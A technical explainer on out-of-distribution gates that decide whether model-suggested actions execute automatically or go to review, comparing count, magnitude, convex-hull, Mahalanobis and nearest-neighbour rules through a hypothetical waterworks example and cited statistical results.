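# Out-of-distribution gating rules for automatic execution of model-suggested actions

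## What an out-of-distribution gate decides

An out-of-distribution (OOD) gate is a rule that controls whether software carries out an action that a model has suggested. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. If the input resembles the training data, the action runs automatically. Otherwise, the action goes to review, where a person decides or a safe default applies. A simple gate can use a count rule, which depends on how many features of the input lie outside the values found in training, or a magnitude rule, which depends on how far outside they lie.

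### From input to action

The model computes a suggested action from input features, such as sensor readings. Before the action is executed, the gate compares the same features with the training cases and either passes the action on for execution or diverts it to review. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, describes this division of labour as "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes an action, rules admit or refuse it, and a host program executes only what the rules admit. The rules in the paper check permissions and limits rather than resemblance to training data, and the paper reports a single demonstration run, so only the architecture applies to an out-of-distribution gate, along with the caveat that an admitted action need not be the best one.

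*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, uses the term "separated rejector" for a gate that works from the input alone. An engineer can attach such a gate to any existing model, and the reason for each block is easy to see, but the gate takes no account of where the model makes mistakes.

Review differs by field. In diagnostic imaging, Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, describe methods that would flag scans outside a model's scope so that a specialist reads them without the model. They consider that workload manageable as long as few cases are flagged. In manufacturing, where production cannot wait for a specialist, the system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) runs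 a conventional controller continuously alongside the learned one. The conventional controller takes over without interrupting production when the learned one produces out-of-range setpoints. This system checks the output, whereas an OOD gate checks the input, but the conventional controller could serve as the safe default for either.

### Why outputs go wrong away from the training data

A trained model returns an output for any input of the right format, however strange. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) use a very small problem to show how wrong that output can be. They trained neural networks on y = x² using only values of x between −3 and 3, then evaluated them between −6 and 6. The networks fitted the curve almost exactly inside the training interval, but outside it they departed from the curve in ways that depended on the type of unit they used. A network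 of ReLU units produces a curve made of straight pieces and extends the last piece beyond the interval. Its slope at x = 3 is about 6, so it continues along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a type common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

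These outputs don't indicate whether an input falls outside the range of the training data, because the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones.

Failure is not certain, though. If the true relationship is |x|, two straight lines that meet at a corner, a ReLU network trained around the corner extrapolates with essentially no error. There is also evidence against runaway errors. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al., 2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess possible without seeing any input. Rocha and colleagues accept the finding and limit their claim to networks that predict an unbounded quantity and lack normalization layers, which keep internal values within bounds. They add that the constant may be the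 more dangerous failure because it looks plausible. For example, nobody will be alarmed by a controller that suggests an average pump setting during an emergency.

### The waterworks example

In a hypothetical example, a waterworks uses a model to suggest a pump setting from 20 sensor readings. The model learned from 1,000 past cases, each pairing the readings at one moment with the setting an operator chose.

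For each sensor, the training range is the interval from the smallest to the largest value in those 1,000 cases. The count rule blocks a suggested action when more than k features lie outside their training ranges. The waterworks uses k = 2, so the rule blocks an action when three or more sensors are out of range.

The magnitude rule needs a measure of how far out a reading lies. For a feature with current value x, the excess is

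excess = max(0, min − x, x − max) / (max − min)

where min and max are the ends of the training range. A reading inside the range has an excess of 0. Dividing by the width of the range makes bars of pressure comparable with degrees of temperature: an excess of 0.5 always means half a range-width beyond the nearer end. (If a sensor never varied in training, the width is zero and the formula breaks down, so the gate needs a separate rule for that sensor.) The simplest magnitude rule blocks when the largest excess among all features passes a limit. The waterworks sets the limit at 0.5.

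The network trained on x² shows one reason why distance from the training range matters. Past the upper end of that range, the true curve and the extended straight line differ by (x − 3)². The range is 6 wide, so this error equals 36 times the square of the excess, measured as a fraction of the width. The error is 0.36 on a true value of about 13 at an excess of 0.1, and 9 on a true value of 36 at an excess of 0.5.

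Now three inputs arrive on different days.

In **Case A**, a broken pressure sensor with a training range of 2 to 6 bar reads 500 bar when the true pressure is 5 bar. Its excess is (500 − 6) / (6 − 2) = 123.5. The other 19 readings are ordinary. If the model lowers the pump speed by 2 percentage points for every extra bar, the fault lowers the suggested speed by 990 points, and the pump stops.

**Case B, the heatwave.** Eight sensors, including the water temperature sensor and several districts' flow meters, read slightly above their training maxima. The water temperature ranged from 4 to 24 °C in training and is now 25 °C, an excess of 0.05 of that range. The largest excess among the eight is 0.08.

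In **Case C**, a burst main pushes the outflow near the top of its range on a January night, when the water temperature is near the bottom of its range. The training cases include values like these separately but never together, because high outflow always meant summer demand. The model suggests more pumping, which feeds the leak.

| Case | Sensors out of range | Largest excess | Count rule (k = 2) | Magnitude rule (limit 0.5) |
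|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken sensor | 1 | 123.5 | runs | blocks |
| B: heatwave | 8 | 0.08 | blocks | runs |
| C: burst main | 0 | 0 | runs | runs |

The count rule allows case A because only one reading is out of range, even though that reading is wildly wrong. The magnitude rule allows the heatwave in case B because no single sensor is far out of range. Setting k = 0 would block case A, and lowering the magnitude limit to 0.05 would block case B. If both thresholds are 0, the rules are identical, since each blocks whenever any feature leaves its range. Neither rule can catch case C at any threshold that lets ordinary inputs through. Catching it requires a distance measure that accounts for how features vary together.

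Cases like C occur in practice, though how often depends on the data. The documentation of dsmextra, a software package for checking ecological models, includes an example based on a survey of sperm whales off the US east coast, with five environmental variables. Of the map's 5,285 cells, 65 have at least one variable outside the range of the survey data, and another 45 have every variable in range but in an unfamiliar combination. A range check alone would therefore pass 45 of the 110 unfamiliar cells.

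Ecologists already compute the quantities behind both rules. Bouchet's *EXtrapolation DETection tool* calculates each variable's excess with the sign reversed and adds up the results. The mapping tool GRASS GIS's *r.mess* can report the worst variable, the sum of the excesses and the number of variables out of range, and Petitpierre and Scherrer's *ecospat.mess* offers much the same three numbers. These tools show where a prediction deserves doubt. They also show that the measures are practical, but because they do not hold back any action, they provide little evidence of how well the measures would work as gates.

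### False blocks, missed cases and coverage

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false block is an action that the gate sends to review even though executing it would have been fine. A missed case is a harmful action that the gate lets run. Coverage is the share of suggested actions that run automatically. Suppose the waterworks model makes 1,000 suggestions and the gate sends 40 to review. If 30 of those 40 would have worked, and 5 of the 960 that ran did damage, coverage is 96%, with 30 false blocks and 5 missed cases.

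Whether a gate has made a false block or missed a case depends on what the action would do, which can't be determined from the input's unfamiliarity alone. If the model gives almost no weight to the broken pressure sensor in case A, the suggestion may be sound and the magnitude rule's block is a false one. In case B, the model's pattern of pumping more in hot weather may still hold one degree higher, in which case the count rule has called out an operator unnecessarily. But the suggested setting may instead drain a reservoir, in which case the magnitude rule has missed a case. Carcaiso, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory*, point out that predictions for such extreme inputs are highly uncertain and yet may be critically important, for instance under climate change. False blocks are also hard to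 count in operation, because nobody sees what the blocked action would have done.

A gate that blocks every action misses no cases but is useless, and even a much less strict gate can greatly reduce autonomous operation. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), on AI supervision of chemical plants, defines "autonomous coverage" as the fraction of operating time that passes without a handover to an operator. Adding a conservative gate lowered it from 1.00 to 0.408. The measure counts time rather than actions, and the paper does not test a count or magnitude rule, so the result is only a general warning about gates.

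### Confidence and damage are separate questions

The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a gate, because an operator cannot tell in advance how confident a given model will be on a given unfamiliar input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that classifiers built from ReLU units almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Kang and colleagues cite contrary evidence that classifiers tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs, so confidence does carry some information.

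Conversely, a model can be uncertain about a familiar input. If operators at the waterworks chose quite different pump settings for nearly identical readings, a new input in that region would pass any range check, but the model would have no good basis for preferring one setting. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer even for inputs well covered by the training data, from novelty rejection, where the input is too dissimilar to the training cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same distinction. Count and magnitude rules deal only with novelty. The model in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) can answer yes, no or undecided, and a deployment can send every undecided case to review. That abstention comes from the model itself, so it cannot replace an independent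 check of the input.

An OOD gate does not assess how much damage an action could do. Adjusting a pump by 1% may be harmless even on an unusual input, while cutting off a district's water deserves a second look even when the readings are ordinary. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents built on language models, describes escalation triggers that halt an agent for human input before irreversible operations, before actions on sensitive data, or when confidence falls below a threshold. None of these triggers involves a comparison with training data. A waterworks could reasonably use them alongside an OOD gate, and an action that passes the gate might still need approval because of what it would do.

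### Where the idea came from

Out-of-distribution gating builds on the older idea of a reject option in pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived an optimum rule for declining to classify a pattern and related the error rate to the rejection rate. The rule rejects ambiguous patterns, for which the probability of error is high. Rejecting patterns because they are novel entered the literature later, and Dubuisson and Masson (1993) treated it as "distance rejection".

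The clearest precedent for the range check comes from chemistry. Regulators use quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. In March 2002, a workshop in Setubal, Portugal, proposed six principles for judging these models, one of which asked for a definition of the domain of applicability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reworked them and agreed on five principles in November 2004, the third of which is "a defined domain of applicability" (OECD, 2004). The principles are worded as recommendations, using "should". According to the OECD's *Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2004), some of those involved worried at first that the principles would become mandatory, but the discussion concluded that they were meant to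 guide validation and help regulators.

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) describes using the range of each descriptor (input feature) as the simplest way to define the domain. It gives the example of a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, fitted on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol lies inside the domain, but methanol is too light and octanol too heavy. In the terms used for the waterworks, this is a count rule with one feature and k = 0.

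The same guidance describes most of the difficulties that gates still face. A box made of separate ranges can include empty regions where nobody has confirmed the relationship, which is case C. A tighter domain makes predictions more reliable but leaves more chemicals without one. Even inside the domain a prediction can fail, for example when a chemical acts by a mechanism that the model does not capture. Small excesses can also matter. In one series of aldehydes, the mechanism of toxicity changes above 10 carbon atoms, and the relationship found for the smaller molecules no longer holds. A magnitude rule with a generous limit would let the first few of those larger molecules through. The domain of applicability is still used in regulation, and is the third item in the OECD (2023) model checklist.

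## Counting out-of-range features: what probability predicts

A training range covers only the values that happened to occur in the training cases, so a count rule sometimes blocks an ordinary input. Probability theory predicts how often this happens. Most of these blocks are false blocks, because a sound model handles ordinary inputs well.

### One feature

Suppose one sensor at the waterworks has 1,000 training readings and a new reading arrives. Assume that the 1,001 readings are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probability. The new reading then has the same chance as every other reading of being the largest, 1 in 1,001, and the same chance of being the smallest. Those are the only two ways to fall outside the training range, so for n training cases

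P(outside) = 2 / (n + 1)

With n = 1,000 earlier readings, the chance that a new reading falls outside their range is about 0.2%, or one in 500. This holds for any shape of distribution, as long as the feature is continuous, so that no two readings tie. If the feature takes only a few values, a new reading will often equal the old maximum instead of exceeding it, and the true chance is lower.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. If the training cases run from January to June, July readings can fall outside the training range far more often than the formula predicts. Neighbouring readings also resemble each other, so false blocks tend to come in runs, for example throughout one hot afternoon.

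The 0.2% is also an average over all the training sets the waterworks might have collected. For a single sensor, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so a rate of 0.1% or 0.3% would be unremarkable.

### Many features

With d features, the expected number out of range is 2d/(n + 1). If the features are independent, the chance that at least one is out of range is

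1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d

The table shows the same calculation for n = 1,000, along with the chance of a block when the rule allows one or two out-of-range features.

| Features | Expected number out of range | Blocked at k = 0 | Blocked at k = 1 | Blocked at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.9% | 0.07% | 0.0009% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| 200 | 0.40 | 33% | 6.1% | 0.8% |

At 100 features, an ordinary input has no feature out of range 81.9% of the time, exactly one 16.4% of the time, and two or more 1.7% of the time. Tolerating a single out-of-range feature removes about nine-tenths of the blocks. If the waterworks model made one suggestion a minute from its 20 sensors, k = 0 would block about 56 ordinary inputs a day, and k = 2 would block about five a year. These figures cover only ordinary inputs and do not measure how well a count detects unfamiliar ones compared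 with other scores.

### Correlated and derived features

The estimate of five a year is too optimistic, because real sensors are not independent. Correlation leaves the expected count unchanged but makes features go out of range together. Suppose the 100 features are really 20 independent sensors, each copied five times. The expected count is still 0.2, but the count can only be a multiple of five, so the gate blocks 3.9% of ordinary inputs at every k from 0 to 4. If all 100 features were independent, it would block 18% at k = 0, 1.7% at k = 1 and about two in a million at k = 4.

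*Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* (Proschan and Shaw, 2020) gives the general result for equally correlated measurements. The paper examines when a trial report contains suspiciously few or many significant differences between patient groups, which also involves counting flags. If d measurements share a common influence, each has a flag probability p that depends on that influence. The count then follows a mixture of binomial distributions with the same mean as under independence. Zero flags are more likely than under independence, because the average of (1 − p)^d is larger than (1 − average p)^d, and high counts are more likely too.

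Medical tests show the size of the effect at moderate correlations. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two blood measurements, each with a range that covers 95% of healthy people. When they raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8, the share of people with either value out of range fell from about 9.5% to 7.8%, while the share with both out rose from about 0.5% to 2.2%. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* found that about 16% of children in the norm sample scored at or below the 5th percentile on at least one of five tests, compared with the 22.6% expected if the tests were independent.

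Derived features are an extreme case. If five model inputs come from one pressure sensor (the current value, the hourly mean, the rate of change and so on), one fault can count five times. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) describes a patient from a large set of veterans' health records with very high creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a very low estimated kidney filtration rate. Laboratories commonly calculate the filtration rate from creatinine, so a count rule could count one kidney problem twice.

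Double counting can help by accident. If the broken pressure sensor in case A had fed five features, the k = 2 rule might have blocked the action instead of letting it run. But it might equally have blocked an action over a harmless reading of 6.1 bar.

### Categories, missing values and shifting ranges

Range checks work poorly on categories. Engineers usually turn a category such as pump type into one column per type, with 1 for the type in use and 0 for the rest. Once one training case has included a type, its column runs from 0 to 1 and can never be out of range. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar categories also pass the check. In a census dataset on income, Yousefzadeh and Cao found that about 7% of test cases had no training case with the same gender, race, country of origin, marital status and type of employer.

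Missing values can undermine a range check in two ways. Many datasets mark them with special numbers. In the FICO credit data that Yousefzadeh and Cao examined, one applicant's latest credit inquiry was "−7" months ago, which can only be a code. Codes like this extend the training range down to values that no real measurement could take, so a faulty reading between the code and the true minimum can pass the check. If the software instead leaves the value blank, a test for "below the minimum or above the maximum" typically returns false, and the gate treats a failed sensor as in range. The output can also be ambiguous, because *out_range* (2024), a function that counts out-of-range variables for habitat models, returns NA, the usual mark for missing data, when a case is inside the ranges.

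Each feature's range depends on only two training cases, the lowest and the highest. If the broken sensor had produced its 500 bar reading once during training, the pressure range would run from 2 to 500 bar, and neither a count rule nor a magnitude rule based on excess would detect the next such fault.

Even with clean data, ranges widen as data accumulate. For a normally distributed feature, the largest of 1,000 values lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9. A reading 3.5 standard deviations above the mean would usually be out of range for the smaller dataset and in range for the larger one. The gate becomes more permissive with each retraining, although the training data may include only one or two cases near the new edge.

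### Repairs and what they cost

Quantile ranges deal with both outliers and widening by using the r-th smallest and r-th largest training values as limits, instead of the smallest and largest. The n training values divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and a new reading is equally likely to land in any of them. Since r gaps lie below the lower limit and r above the upper one, the chance of falling outside is 2r/(n + 1). With r = 5 and n = 1,000, this is about 1%, and up to four absurdly high readings in the training data cannot push the upper limit beyond the genuine values. If r grows in proportion to n, the limits approach fixed values instead of widening.

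The drawback is that many more ordinary readings fall out of range. With 100 independent features and r = 5, the chance of at least one rises from 18% to 63%, and k must be 3 to bring false blocks back down to 1.8%. Some values the model saw in training also count as unfamiliar. Laboratory medicine accepts a higher rate of out-of-range results per test. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* points out that a standard reference interval leaves out 5% of healthy people by design, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* calculates that 20 independent tests would give a healthy person a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result.

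Trimmed or robust limits do not withstand every kind of contamination either. *Reference Interval Estimation from Mixed Distributions using Truncation Points* estimated limits from hospital records that mixed healthy and sick patients, using a method designed to discount the sick ones. When the healthier groups were left out, the limits for haemoglobin and platelets stayed fairly stable, but the upper limit for white blood cells shifted substantially.

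The obvious fix for derived features is to group them by source and count each physical sensor once. Someone must then record where every feature comes from and keep the record current. Grouping also removes the accidental protection in case A, so the gate needs another check for a single extreme reading. And a group of five features that are not exact copies is up to five times as likely as a single feature to contain an out-of-range value, so the 2/(n + 1) formula no longer applies to the group.

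Alternatively, one can leave the features unchanged and correct the expected count by simulation. Psychologists do this with batteries of tests. *Clinical Assessment of Visual Motion Perception in Children With Brain Damage* measured the correlations among three tasks in a control group, then simulated how often healthy children would have at least one abnormally low score. *Cognitive impairment indicator for the neuropsychological test batteries* used a similar simulation to set a count-based definition of impairment. For a gate, this method is weakest at the extremes, because correlations estimated from ordinary days may understate how often sensors leave their ranges together.

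A rule can weight each feature by its importance to the model, add up the weights of the out-of-range features, and block the action when the total passes a limit. This reduces blocks over readings that the model barely uses. But importance scores come from the training data, so a sensor that hardly varied in training will get a low score because the model could not learn its effect. The rule then gives that sensor little weight when it does go out of range, even though its effect is unknown. The weights also need recalculating after every retraining.

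### The convex hull

None of these repairs touches case C, the burst main, which lies in an empty corner of the box formed by the training ranges.

A stricter boundary is the convex hull of the training cases, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. With one feature, the hull is the training range. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data. A hull check could catch case C, since no average of cold, low-flow days and warm, high-flow days gives a cold day with high flow.

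With many features, however, it would also catch nearly everything else. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the hull and cites a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 0 as d grows if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points. At d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion training points.

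They found the same sharp drop in real images. They took the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent each picture and kept a random selection. With a million ImageNet training images, 90% of test images lay inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since image models perform very well anyway, they conclude that extrapolation in this sense is "not necessarily to be avoided" and does not indicate how well a model will do on new data.

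The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted. Almost every new point is therefore beyond all the training points in some direction. A theorem in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) bounds the number of training cases needed for the hull to have an even chance of containing a given point. The bounds depend on α, the smallest share of the distribution on one side of any flat cut through the point. At least 1/(2α) cases are needed, and (3d + 1)/α are always enough. If the waterworks' 20 sensors were independent and normally distributed, an input at a typical distance from the average would have an α of about 4 in a million, so the waterworks would need at least 130,000 cases, but it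 has 1,000. A hull check would send the great majority of ordinary inputs to review, while a range check with k = 0 would block 3.9% of them.

### Replies to the hull result

Real tables of data are less extreme because their features are correlated. Yousefzadeh and Cao found 15% of test cases outside the hull in the veterans' records, which have 23 features and 838,860 training cases. The share was 54% in the FICO data, also with 23 features, and 52% in the census data. In *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022), they object that the high-dimensional result leaves out the many applications with 10 to 50 features, and that people could use it to dismiss extrapolation as trivial. They want systems to report when and in which directions they extrapolate, but they don't want a ban, because only an expert in the field can judge whether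 a particular extrapolation is justified. Reporting without a ban seems right for gates as well. These test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so a strict hull rule on the FICO data would have sent more than half of fairly ordinary cases to review.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) argues that Balestriero and colleagues looked in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 numbers to between 2 and 16, then ran the classifiers on the reconstructed values. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and in that small space nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

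This calls for caution. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and the compressed pictures wrongly suggested that some lay inside. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, reports that test images fall outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional space that the network learned. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his small space keeps what the classifier needs, but it covers only simple networks on two small image collections.

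His other finding matters more for gating. With 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted errors better and more reliably. An image just outside the hull was likely to be classified correctly if it was close to a training image, and images far from any training image were at greater risk of misclassification even when they were inside the hull.

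Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, reached a similar conclusion for models that predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces on them. Almost all accurate predictions fell outside the hull, and hull membership carried no information about the error. The density of training cases around the new point did track the error, although the relationship varied with the material and the model.

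### What is left of "no extrapolation"

A policy that forbids automatic action "outside the training data" therefore needs to specify a boundary. With a single feature, as in the OECD's alcohol example, the range and the hull are the same, and a strict rule is workable. With hundreds of features, a strict hull rule would end automatic execution without doing much to identify dangerous actions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull calculation "ultimately useless" when features outnumber training cases, because a new point almost never lies inside. A strict range rule stays workable with more features, since its false blocks grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, but only because it accepts all the empty corners of the box.

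Some extrapolation is also provably safe. *Into the danger zone* (2026) identifies classes of extremely smooth functions for which the error outside the training region shrinks at a known rate as data accumulate, even under large shifts. A waterworks could rely on this guarantee only if it knew its system behaved that smoothly, and valves that snap shut at a set pressure do not behave that way.

The waterworks can still use one strict rule, which is to block every input outside the affine hull of the training cases. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes such inputs from those that lie outside only the convex hull. The affine hull is the flat surface that the training cases span when the weights still add up to 1 but may be negative. If the total flow equalled the sum of the district flows in every training case, an input where the figures don't add up lies off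 that surface, however moderate each reading is. With more training cases than features and some tolerance for measurement noise, the rule will almost never block an ordinary input.

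## Measuring how far inputs deviate, and how this compares with counting

A magnitude rule can compare scores other than the largest excess with its limit. Some add up many small deviations, and others account for how features normally vary together. Different scores can give opposite results for the same input.

### Scores that treat each feature separately

The largest excess depends only on the worst reading, while the sum of the excesses, which GRASS's *r.exdet* calculates for maps, depends on all of them. If the eight excesses in case B, the heatwave, average 0.05, their sum is 0.4, five times the largest.

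Either way, a reading inside its training range contributes nothing. An input with all 20 readings just below their maxima scores 0, the same as an average day. The standardised deviation avoids this. For a feature with training mean m and standard deviation s, it is

z = (x − m) / s

and the sum of squares over d features is

S = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each term averages 1 for ordinary inputs, so S averages d. Squaring gives large deviations a lot of weight. One reading 4 standard deviations from its mean adds 16, as much as 16 readings at 1 standard deviation each.

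### Scores that use joint structure

None of these scores can tell case C, the burst main in January, from a busy summer day. The outflow is high on both days, and the water temperature is about equally far from its mean, only in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance does separate them:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m is the list of training means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of features varies together. Its inverse shrinks deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot and stretches deviations in directions where they vary little. With two standardised features and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

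D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose outflow and temperature have a correlation of 0.8. In case C the outflow is 2.5 standard deviations above its mean and the temperature 2.5 below, so D² = 62.5. On a summer day with both readings 2.5 above, D² = 6.9. The sum of the squared standardized deviations is 12.5 on both days.

The next table applies the scores to all 20 sensors. It assumes normally distributed readings, a correlation of 0.8 among the sensors that respond to the weather, and ordinary values for every reading not specified in a case. For normally distributed data, 1% of ordinary inputs have a D² above 37.6, and the same limit holds for S if the features are independent.

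| Score | Limit | A: broken sensor | B: heatwave | C: burst main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 37.6 | about 630,000, blocks | about 110, blocks | about 30, runs |
| Mahalanobis D² | 37.6 | at least 630,000, blocks | about 27, runs | about 80, blocks |

The eight sensors outside their training ranges during the heatwave usually rise together, so the Mahalanobis distance measures the heatwave as one fairly large move in a familiar direction.

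Unseen combinations can be very common. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) compared the conditions in which an Australian shrub grows with conditions worldwide. Of 10,785 points inside the range of each variable, 6,617 (61%) had a combination that did not fit the correlations in the reference data. The share was under 1% for in-range cells in the sperm whale survey.

A count rule can also use joint structure if the gate first rotates the data. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) describes a box built from the ranges of principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original features. For outflow and temperature, one such component is the difference between the two standardised readings. Case C lies about 8 standard deviations out on that component, so a plain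 range check on it would block the case. The weakness in case C comes from checking raw features one at a time, and a magnitude rule that checks them this way has the same weakness.

The Mahalanobis distance needs a good estimate of Σ. With 20 features, Σ has 210 distinct entries, which 1,000 cases are enough to estimate. With 200 features it has 20,100, and with more features than cases it has no inverse. Σ also can't be inverted when some features are exact duplicates or sums of others, so software such as the ecology package *mop* has a tolerance setting for linear dependencies. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator in the two-feature formula approaches 0, so a tiny disagreement between two almost identical sensors produces an enormous distance, and this sensitivity is most extreme under the affine-hull rule.

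It also matters whether the values follow a normal distribution. For image classifiers, engineers compute the distance on a network's internal values. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why this works well for some networks and poorly for others. A limit set to pass 95% of ordinary images also let through 31% of unfamiliar images on one network and 58% on another, slightly more accurate one. In the second network, the overall size of the internal values varied far more than a normal distribution allows. Images that produced small values, often including plain black ones, seemed close to the training data whether or not they were. Rescaling each image's values to the same overall size consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

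### Leverage and nearest neighbours

For regression models, chemists often use leverage,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X holds the training cases, one per row, with an extra column of ones for the intercept. In a linear regression, the variance of the fitted value at x is h times the noise variance, so leverage measures how poorly the training cases pin down the line at that point. This holds only if the relationship really is linear.

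The average leverage of the training cases is p/n for p parameters and n cases, and the usual warning level is three times that, 3p/n. CIMtools, a software package for models of chemical reactions, takes p as the number of variables plus one. With 20 variables and 1,000 training cases, the waterworks would have a warning level of 3 × 21 / 1,000 = 0.063. Case A, with a leverage above 600, and case C, at about 0.08, exceed this level, but the heatwave, at about 0.03, does not.

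Leverage is the Mahalanobis distance on another scale, since h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). The strictness of the 3p/n cutoff therefore depends heavily on the number of features. With 20 features, the cutoff corresponds to a D² of about 62, which ordinary, normally distributed inputs exceed about 4 times in a million. With one feature, it corresponds to a D² of about 5, which 2.5% of such inputs exceed.

All these scores measure distance from the centre of the data, but there may be no data near the centre. If the waterworks had trained its model only on cases from January and July, an April day with average readings would have a Mahalanobis distance near 0, although nothing like it occurred in training. The distance to the nearest training case, or the average distance to the k nearest, detects such gaps. In Bonnasse-Gahot's image experiments, this kind of distance worked better than hull membership.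 Using it requires storing and searching the training cases, and someone must decide how to scale the features, because a sensor in millibars would otherwise outweigh one in bars.

Sahigara and colleagues note that there is no standard limit for this distance. The default in CIMtools is the average nearest-neighbour distance among the training cases plus half a standard deviation. If those distances roughly follow a bell curve, about 31% of the training cases exceed the limit. CIMtools therefore documents one convention that would block almost a third of familiar inputs and another that, with 20 features, would block practically none.

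### Counts, sums and maxima on the same inputs

Rules can be compared fairly only if their false-block rates are similar. This example uses 20 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The count rule blocks if at least four features are more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. The sum rule blocks if the sum of the squared feature values exceeds 37.6, and the maximum rule blocks if any feature is more than 3.48 standard deviations from the mean. The table gives each rule's probability of blocking, calculated exactly and then rounded, for ordinary inputs and three kinds of shift.

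| Rule | Ordinary input | One feature shifted by 6 | Ten features shifted by 2 | All 20 shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1.2% | 5% | 88% | 40% |
| Sum of squares | 1.0% | 92% | 96% | 56% |
| Maximum | 1.0% | 99% | 52% | 12% |

A single feature shifted by 6 is almost certain to lie beyond 2, but it adds only one to the count. The counting rule catches the input only if at least three of the other 19 features also lie beyond 2, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. The maximum rule misses nearly half of the inputs with ten moderate shifts, because each shifted feature has only a 7% chance of exceeding 3.48. The sum of squares rises by an average of 36 in the first case and 40 in the second, which is why its results are so similar.

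The count does worse than the sum in all three columns of shifted inputs, even though its false-block rate is slightly higher. It is also hard to tune, because k must be a whole number. Requiring five features instead of four would cut false blocks from 1.2% to 0.2%, and getting a rate in between would require changing the limit of 2 as well.

The waterworks' count rule has much wider limits, and with k = 2 it blocks almost no ordinary inputs, but it also has low sensitivity. If its training ranges end about 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, so that 0.2% of ordinary readings fall outside them, it would block roughly 15% of inputs with ten features shifted by 2 standard deviations, and fewer than 0.1% of inputs with a single feature shifted by 6.

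### Sparse and dense shifts

Statisticians call a shift sparse if it affects few features and dense if it affects many. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, work out when a sum of squares or a maximum is the better test as the number of features d grows. A shift in one feature must be at least about d^(1/4) standard deviations for the sum to detect it, and about √(2 ln d) for the maximum. With a million features, these thresholds are 32 and 5.3. With 20 features they are 2.1 and 2.4, too close to favour either test, which fits the small gap between 92% and 99% in the table.

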